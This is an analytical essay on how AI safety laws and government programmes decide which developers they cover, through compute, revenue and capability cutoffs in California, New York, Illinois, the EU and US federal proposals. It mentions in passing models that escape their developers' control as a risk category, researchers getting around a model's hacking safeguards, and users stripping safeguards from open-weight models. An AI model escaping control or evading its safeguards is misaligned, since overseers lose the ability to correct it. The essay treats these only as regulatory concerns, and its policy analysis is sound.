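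Because a model had to meet both the compute test and the cost test, falling computing prices would have raised the effective compute cutoff. Suppose computing costs $1 for every 10^18 operations. Then 10^26 operations cost $100 million, and the two tests have the same cutoff. If the price halves, a developer can use 2 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million. A model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations would then cost $75 million instead of $150 million, and would no longer be covered.

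From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation. The agency could therefore have exempted more models, but it could not have covered one that a developer trained from scratch for less than $100 million. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) complained in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that the final bill had no way to update its definitions except for inflation. They were right about the $100 million threshold but overlooked the agency's power to change the compute figure.

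The developer also made its own estimate of the cost. Bommasani and colleagues warn about such arrangements, citing an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether they were covered, and with which few complied.

The duties above the threshold were heavy. Before training, a developer needed a written safety plan, protection against theft of the model and a way to shut it down completely. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. Fines could reach up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for repeat violations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed.

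Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it looked only at the largest models, and asked a group of experts for advice.

### The investors' case for revenue

Before the experts finished, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published its own proposal. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argued that legislators who want to spare startups should base thresholds on companies' revenue instead of how they build models. Guido Appenzeller invests in AI startups for the firm, and Matt Perault runs its AI policy.

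The first argument for a revenue cutoff is that spending is a poor guide to a company's size. A few researchers could raise more than $100 million, put most of it into computing, and exceed a $100 million cost cutoff with no lawyers and no product. A company with high revenue, by contrast, can afford to comply.

They also argue that nobody can say what a model cost when several companies contributed to it. One of their examples is a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by further training Llama, Meta's open-weight model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, while the research behind the model at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. They also estimate that up to 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final run.

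This is a good objection to a law that refers only to "the cost of the model". It is weaker against SB 1047, which counted only the computing power used in training, priced it at average market rates and had a separate test for adapting somebody else's model. Those rules would still have left out most of the research spending, but a developer could have applied them.

Their third argument is that any compute figure goes out of date. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a later conversation between the two, Appenzeller calls a fixed number "a time bomb". He says a common AI chip today performs about four quadrillion operations a second, a thousand times more than a decade ago. At that speed, a single chip would need almost 800 years to perform 10^26 operations. If chips become another 1,000 times faster in the next decade, one chip could do it in about 290 days. An agency could update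 the figure, but Appenzeller and Perault doubt that any regulator could keep up.

Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, as they intend, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. The size of the cutoff matters as much as the choice of measure. Their article mentions a $550 billion cutoff from a federal competition bill and a $100 billion revenue cutoff from a Texas proposal as possible models. In 2025, either would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most capable models. The firm also has an obvious interest, since it invests in startups that spend heavily long before they earn much.

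### Matching the cutoff to the purpose

The experts published their report in June 2025, three weeks after the investors' article. Their main advice on cutoffs was to start with what the rule is for:

- If legislators want to encourage startups, they can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue.
- If they want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they should look at how a model performs in tests of that ability.
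- If they are worried about widespread disruption, they should look at how many people and businesses depend on the model.

Bommasani and colleagues warned against using general measures of company size for frontier models. DeepSeek had shown that a fairly small company could build an influential and potentially risky model. Even OpenAI and Anthropic could look small if a law counted employees. A revenue test could cover a huge company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

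They did not want legislators to rely on compute alone either, because it ignores how people use a model and because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. They thought it worked best as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding developers that deserved a closer look. Test results measure danger more directly, but officials would have to agree on which tests to trust. A developer also gets the results only after training, which is too late for a rule about how to train safely.

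A law with two purposes, such as preventing catastrophes and sparing startups, may need two cutoffs. Arnold and Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI suggested this in comments on a draft of the report. They recommended using tests of a model's abilities alongside compute. They also suggested exempting some groups, such as small businesses, or giving them lighter duties.

### How SB 53 reached $500 million

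California's next bill, SB 53, uses two tiers. A company that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". The revenue test includes income unrelated to AI.

Every frontier developer must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It must also publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

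An earlier version had put the revenue cutoff at $100 million. According to the committee's analysis, legislators raised it to $500 million as part of a set of amendments made "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments

- removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030,
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and
- took away the state attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

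California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law's definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Arnold and Bernardo had predicted that legislators would drop any means of updating the law unless somebody championed it. They were partly right, since an annual recommendation is weaker than a power to change the rule.

The phrase "to address opposition concerns" is better evidence than timing alone, because it gives the legislature's reason for the amendments. But it refers to all the amendments together, and the analysis doesn't name anyone who asked for the $500 million cutoff. The higher cutoff helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. Google, Meta and OpenAI had revenue far above both figures, so they gained from the lower fines and the lack of audits but not from the new cutoff.

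The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill. The analysis quotes their argument that it should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They quoted the experts' warning about DeepSeek. They also said the bill applied only to developers with at least $500 million of revenue, but it also gave smaller frontier developers reporting duties.

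Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association. A mandatory rule that also covered smaller rivals would have suited them, as such rules generally suit the largest firms. But the groups had made the same argument against SB 1047, and it may just have been a convenient reason to oppose both bills. Legislators kept the revenue test.

Anthropic supported SB 53, and its letter praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which it thought were less likely to build powerful models. In July 2025 it had proposed covering developers with $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025). The revenue figure matches the earlier version of SB 53, but the match could be a coincidence because $100 million is a round number. Anthropic then supported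 the bill's later, higher cutoff, although it would have been above either one and a lower cutoff would have put more of its smaller rivals under the full rules.

The venture capital firm a16z complained that even a $500 million revenue cutoff was too low, because one startup had reached that annual rate after about 15 months. But companies usually calculate an annual rate by multiplying their latest month's sales by 12. If the startup's sales had grown steadily from zero, its revenue over the previous 12 months would have been only about $320 million. SB 53 also would not have applied to it at all unless it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

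### New York, Illinois and the EU

Coverage under New York's RAISE Act originally depended on a developer's spending. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had trained a frontier model costing more than $5 million in computing and had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, or one distilled from such a model for more than $5 million. The $5 million figure therefore mattered mainly for distilled models, which can have many of a large model's abilities but cost much less.

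Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amendments replaced the spending tests with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. From January 2027, developers above the revenue threshold must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

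Andreessen Horowitz had asked for this switch from spending to revenue, and Perault had specifically criticised the New York bill's cost tests. The request may not have caused the change. By December, California had already passed a law with a revenue test, and copying it spared developers from working out two definitions.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California legislators had dropped a similar requirement less than a year earlier.

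Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. It can use an EU code of practice to show that it complies. It can also argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

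The European Commission can add a model below the compute threshold based on other criteria, including test results, the size of the training data and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A panel of scientists can alert officials to models that the threshold misses. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

The EU's approach is closest to what the California experts recommended, because it uses compute as a first filter and lets officials correct the filter's mistakes. It also gives developers less certainty, since a company whose models are trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations cannot be sure that it will stay exempt.

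### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law with the same main cutoffs as California's law. According to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), the draft covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

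The money test changed before the safety rules were introduced as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, now defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development. A very large developer has more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter Amuse on X, explains that the $10 billion covers the previous three years and includes affiliates.

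Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an annual audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers must also hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the plan is good enough.

The spending test addresses one of the investors' objections, because it counts research and failed experiments as well as the final training run. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also counts money spent on security and evaluation. A developer with $990 million of other spending would become a large developer if it spent $10 million on safety tests. This could discourage testing, but only for a company very close to the threshold.

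Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), recommended covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Compared with its 2025 proposal, Anthropic raised the revenue figure fivefold, limited it to AI revenue and added a compute test.

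The differences between "and" and "or" matter as much as the dollar figures. Suppose that each of four companies has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and that its spending has been the same for three years:

| Company | SB 53 and the June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 million of AI revenue, $200 million of AI spending a year | Large | Lowest tier | Covered |
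| No revenue, $3 billion of AI spending a year | Not large | Lowest tier | Covered |
| $60 million of AI revenue, $2 billion of AI spending a year | Not large | Large | Covered |
| Retailer with $80 billion of revenue, none from AI, and $200 million of AI spending a year | Large | Lowest tier | Not covered |

The laboratory with no revenue could be building one of the most capable models in the world and still avoid the heavier duties under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. This is the main weakness of tests that require a company to meet both a compute and a revenue cutoff. Anthropic's alternative test would cover the laboratory. For the retailer, counting only AI revenue addresses the experts' concern about companies that are only experimenting.

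The FRONTIER Act would also replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still waiting for a hearing, which Obernolte hoped to get in November.

### The draft bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing a draft bill to members of Congress. Most coverage focused on a provision that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Unlike the thresholds above, this one limits what the government can do about a covered model rather than which developers the bill covers.

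Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the government could not block a model that might kill only a few people, but the developer would still have other duties. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* lists duties including safety plans, reports on new models, whistleblower protections and incident reports to the Commerce Department. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) claimed that the government could not regulate such a model, which leaves out these duties. The bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports.

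Press reports did not give the draft bill's size cutoff. Anthropic said the bill represented the proposals in its June framework, so the framework's cutoffs are the best available guide.

However, the draft was narrower than the framework in other ways. The framework covered four kinds of risk, including AI systems that speed up dangerous research, while the draft's power to block a model covered only three: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The framework also offered several ways to stop a dangerous model, including letting an agency act directly. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one.

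The damage figures in Anthropic's draft resemble those in California's SB 53 but serve a different purpose. SB 53 requires large developers to plan for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Under the draft, the government can intervene only if it finds such a risk and shows that it is imminent. A similar threshold is therefore much more favourable to developers in the draft.

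Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposed bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Other safety advocates were angrier and said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic then said it would rewrite part of the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

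The draft is unusually direct evidence of what a large developer wants from Congress, but it cannot explain the cutoffs in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced almost three months earlier. Anthropic's framework came before that bill and also used a $1 billion spending figure. However, the framework made the figure an alternative to revenue, while the bill made it an additional requirement, so even if the sponsors borrowed the figure, they did not adopt the framework's test.

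### What the other large developers wanted

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, but their positions on particular cutoffs are harder to establish. OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules in June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposal for giving much more detail on how federal law should override state law than on which developers it should cover. This suggests that OpenAI cared more about having a single national law than about the exact cutoff, which makes sense because the company would be above any likely cutoff.

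Amuse on X, citing the Washington Examiner, reported in September that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing parts of the FRONTIER Act. The tiers were already in the bill by then, so the reported support shows that OpenAI could accept the cutoffs, but not that it chose them.

Federal lobbying disclosure forms list a company's total spending and the bills it lobbied on, but they do not require it to reveal the wording or numbers it asked for. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones, but that increase does not show whether it sought a particular compute or revenue cutoff.

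The closest evidence of Google's and Meta's views on cutoffs is the trade groups' letter about SB 53. Because trade groups speak for many members, the letter does not establish what either company itself wanted. If it does reflect their views, they did not get the change they asked for.

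## Voluntary government testing of advanced AI models

The US government tests advanced AI models by agreement with their developers, and it has not published a minimum size for taking part. Under an executive order of June 2026, a model qualifies for review if it is good enough at hacking, regardless of the size of the company that built it, but officials have worked mostly with a few large developers. The programme's rules were still secret in November. A developer may lawfully refuse to take part, but in June the government used other means to force one to withdraw its best models.

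### Promises and testing agreements before the order

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. The White House gathered the signatories itself and set no entry threshold. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release and to protect the models' parameters from theft. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could sign without having a model that qualified.

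*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting parameters, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security that kept its methods private would also have scored zero. The scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders could not verify the promises than that companies broke them.

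Under voluntary testing agreements, government staff examine companies' AI models directly. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024 with the US Commerce Department office that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Helpers Blog's *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). CAISI made these agreements company by company, without a published size or capability threshold.

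CAISI could not test many more developers even if they volunteered. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so CAISI's budget would pay for about ten. By November 2026 the office had been renamed, with "Super Intelligence" replacing "AI". It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders could no longer see what its tests had found.

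### How the June 2026 order works

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws without human help. President Trump signed an executive order on such models on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the procedure:

1. Several agencies design a classified test of hacking ability and decide how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model".
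2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would count.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

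The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the government receives a model on 1 March, partners could have it on 31 March, but the order sets no deadline for public release.

The order uses a capability threshold and, unlike the state laws on frontier models, does not mention a developer's revenue, staff or computing power. A company with ten employees and one with $100 billion of revenue would each qualify if, and only if, its model passed the hacking test. The test measures the danger from hacking much more directly than size does, but it measures no other danger. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would not qualify if it were poor at hacking.

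Because the threshold is classified, a developer cannot tell on its own whether a model is covered. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the government could publish the threshold and keep only its testing methods secret. Export rules for encryption worked this way for decades, stating the key lengths that triggered controls so that companies knew whether their products were covered. A published threshold might tempt developers to train models just below it, much as some banks stay just under asset thresholds. But developers who talk to the NSA can learn roughly what the threshold is anyway, so secrecy mostly disadvantages developers who don't.

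### A narrower test in the framework

The order directed officials to work out the details in a voluntary framework by August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open-weight models, and sources expected it to exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

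The words "state-of-the-art" could make the threshold depend on how a model compares with others. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of bank computer. A fixed test of hacking ability would cover the model for as long as it can do this, and would also cover every other developer whose model gains the same ability. A test of whether a model is state-of-the-art may stop covering the first model when better ones appear, even though it can still break into the same computers. Such a test would mostly select the few companies that can afford to build the best models, which is close to what a size cutoff does.

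Developers that take part must also keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that officials want to see models as close to launch as possible. A review that late could delay sales of a finished product, whereas an earlier review could run while the developer was still working on the model.

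### Who was consulted

In late April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an AI safety order, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony a few hours before. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last minute calls* reports that Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had just told Trump that the order's reviews could slow AI development.

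The draft that Trump rejected allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order he signed 12 days later allowed 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, called this a minor win for the industry and found the rest of the order much the same as the draft. It also listed company complaints that had not led to changes, including one about the government's power to decide which models are covered.

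The industry therefore seems to have shortened the review but not moved the threshold, at least in the order. Whether the shorter review counts as capture depends on how long a proper test takes, and officials have not published an estimate. If NSA testers can find a model's dangerous abilities in three weeks, the public lost nothing when the limit fell from 90 days to 30.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which reportedly returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. On 4 August officials showed the final version to a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios reported in September that officials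 did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely partly on memory.

Other developers may not volunteer because they know too little about the programme, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Secrecy can therefore have the same effect as a size threshold, even though size is not part of the formal test. A small company with a dangerous model would qualify, but it would need an invitation to learn the programme's terms.

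### Still unpublished in November

Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and then sued. The two sides agreed in September on which documents the government would look for. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list, which includes

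- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July,
- a May draft of the executive order, and
- 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

The first of the 28 messages is from 25 June, so the programme was running more than a month before officials completed its framework. The government says it must keep the names on the list secret because they come from confidential customer lists. If partners are usually chosen from developers' customer lists, a hospital or water company that buys from none of these developers may have little chance of early access.

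Even if Protect Democracy wins, it may not learn who shaped the rules. Its request covers the text of the framework, the trusted partners and the legal basis, but not the edits that the three developers sent back, which would be the most important evidence for investigating capture. By contrast, the SEC published the letters it received when it set the entry minimums for its 2004 programme.

### How voluntary is it?

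On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. The department lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and coordinate with the government on future models. Public access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

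OpenAI had planned a broad launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared the broad launch about two weeks later.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that published the fuller argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the government now sets the standard a model must meet and decides who may use it early and when the public may have it. It holds that no single step amounts to licensing, but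 together they do, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The article also warns that an administration could secretly give early access to one political party and not the other. Some critics on the right agree about the licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary approval system from the start.

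The order says that it does not authorise any licensing requirement, and Just Security points out that it could not lawfully have created one without a statute. But export controls rest on a separate law, and another clause of the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The licensing clause therefore does not restrict the export control power that the government used against Anthropic.

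Conner's case is weaker on what Anthropic did to provoke the shutdown. The framework did not exist in June, so the government cannot have been punishing the company for refusing to join it. Anthropic had also been under a testing agreement with the Commerce Department since 2024. An unnamed official told Politico that the government imposed the controls after "begging them for hours to work with us", which suggests a dispute over one urgent request.

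But these facts are not very reassuring for other developers. Volunteering for government testing did not protect Anthropic. A real licensing system would at least tell developers what they had to do and would usually let them appeal a refusal. Conner's description seems fair for the few companies whose models worry the government most, but there is little sign that officials have put similar pressure on anyone else.

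The threat also changes what a voluntary supervisor has to offer its members. In 2004 the SEC had to offer investment banks lighter capital rules to get them to join. The AI framework gives developers benefits such as confidentiality and a say in choosing partners, but these are small compared with the loss of a flagship product for 19 days. If developers join mainly to avoid that loss, officials can ask for a great deal before any of them leaves.

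### Proposals for a FINRA for AI

In July 2026 several people proposed replacing these improvised arrangements with a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the SEC's supervision. Brokers must join and help fund it. An AI version with the same features would be mandatory, and any size cutoff for membership would be a coverage threshold.

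Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for such a body and wanted it running by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing. Thomas, who had suggested the idea in April, complained that these proposals contained little detail on how the body would work, and published a detailed design in Lawfare.

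| | Who would have to join | Who would pay | Who would supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Not settled in detail, but its rules would also cover foreign models | The industry | The federal government |
| Bessent's reported plan | Frontier developers, with no reported cutoff | Not reported | The SEC |
| Thomas | US developers with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations | Computing providers, through a levy they would pass on to customers | A new Commerce Department agency built from part of CAISI |

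#### The case for it

Thomas argues that a private body could pay engineers $1 million a year and write rules quickly, which Congress rarely allows a government agency to do. Such a body might also be more independent, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but could not dismiss the board of a private non-profit.

The design includes protections against capture. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. The supervising agency would have to approve every rule, and could write its own if the body failed to act. The agency would also set the membership threshold and eventually replace the compute test with a capability test. Thomas gives the agency control of the threshold because membership decides who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, so incumbents would want to set it in their own favour.

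Another provision could undo some of this. A candidate for an independent seat would need the support of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the independent members. Thomas wants independent members whom the industry respects, but on a board like FINRA's, which has ten industry members, five of them could block anyone they thought too strict.

Thomas also expects members to support enforcement because they want officials to scrutinise their rivals. This rivalry may help enforce rules that burden some companies more than others, but it would not help when all members prefer a weak rule. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme expelled nobody for poor performance in its first decade. The supervisor's power to step in is therefore the more important protection.

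#### Cato's objections

The Cato Institute accepts that the risks from frontier models are real and that existing agencies are poorly equipped to assess them. But it doubts that a FINRA for AI would stay private or fast, and expects it to go the way of the stock exchanges. In 1934 Congress let the exchanges largely govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in. Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules.

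The Constitution also limits Congress's ability to hand coercive power to a private body, and courts look for a public official with the final say. In a preliminary ruling in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could block a model worth billions of dollars would face the same challenge. More government review would reduce that legal risk but bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

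Cato instead proposes several specialised private evaluators, each under an agency with expertise in its subject. One for hacking might report to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The government would make, or promptly review, any decision to punish a developer or block a model.

Specialised bodies would probably have more expertise, but competition between evaluators could be a weakness. Developers who can choose their evaluator may look for the most lenient one, as borrowers can with credit rating agencies. Cato recognises this risk and proposes minimum federal standards for all evaluators. Like Thomas, it would leave the capability threshold to a government body, in this case CAISI.

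#### What happened instead

Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, and by early December neither Congress nor the administration had set up a FINRA-style body. The administration instead took a looser approach. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

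The companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with an independent outside auditor and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised to name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies.

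The accord uses outside audits like those in some FINRA-style proposals, but without compulsory membership or a body that can punish anyone. The evidence from Responsible Care is discouraging, since compulsory outside audits had no discernible effect on its members' emissions. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. Until then, its main advantage over the 2023 commitments is that auditors will see evidence that companies do not publish.

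### The EU's code of practice

The European Union also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, but the duties it covers are mandatory. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of such models. A third chapter, on safety and security, is only for developers of models that the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk.

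A developer that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. One that does not sign must show compliance another way and, according to the Commission, may receive more requests for information. The Commission can also take a developer's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or €3 billion for a company with €100 billion of turnover, so even a modest reduction could save a lot of money.

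The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and many small European firms. The code has no entry threshold, and signing places relatively few demands on a small firm if its models are not powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

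Meta still has to obey the Act despite its refusal, but it gave up an easier way of proving compliance. It could estimate the consequences of that choice because both the Act and the code are public. An American developer outside the August briefing cannot do the same for the White House framework, because it does not know exactly what joining would require and the government has never said what might happen if a developer refused.

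## Whether size cutoffs would miss dangerous smaller AI developers

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Two years later Z.ai, a Chinese company with little revenue, released a model that can build working cyberattacks without human help. Z.ai falls outside California's stricter rules. But the largest developers tend to reach new dangerous abilities first, so a cutoff that covers only them can at least give officials some warning.

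### Newsom's argument, two years on

Newsom objected to judging a model by its cost and computing power instead of its actual risks. He wrote that the bill would have applied strict standards to the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether a system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He did not name a small model that was already dangerous.

The argument that size cutoffs would miss dangerous smaller developers is stronger now than in 2024. Suppose one developer spends $1 billion working out how to make a model that can break into hospital computers. A second developer copies the methods, trains its own model on the first model's answers and gets most of that ability for $20 million. The second model can do nearly as much damage, but its developer falls below the cutoffs and may have hardly anyone working on safeguards.

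If the second developer also publishes the model's weights, nobody can withdraw it. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, users can strip out the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government.)

Newsom's alternative also has a weakness, because officials cannot judge a model's actual risk until they know the model exists, and they know least about small developers. Newsom also wanted rules to rest on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite his veto message as an example of this demand and reply that too high a standard of evidence can block the rules that would produce the evidence. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept a compute cutoff and added one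 for revenue.

### Who could fall below the line

Revenue cutoffs can miss well-funded laboratories that sell little. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year while planning to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Even if such a laboratory exceeded SB 53's compute cutoff, it would not have to send summaries of the risks from its internal use of models to the state, because that duty also depends on revenue. This gap is odd because internal use is the main source of risk at a laboratory that releases nothing.

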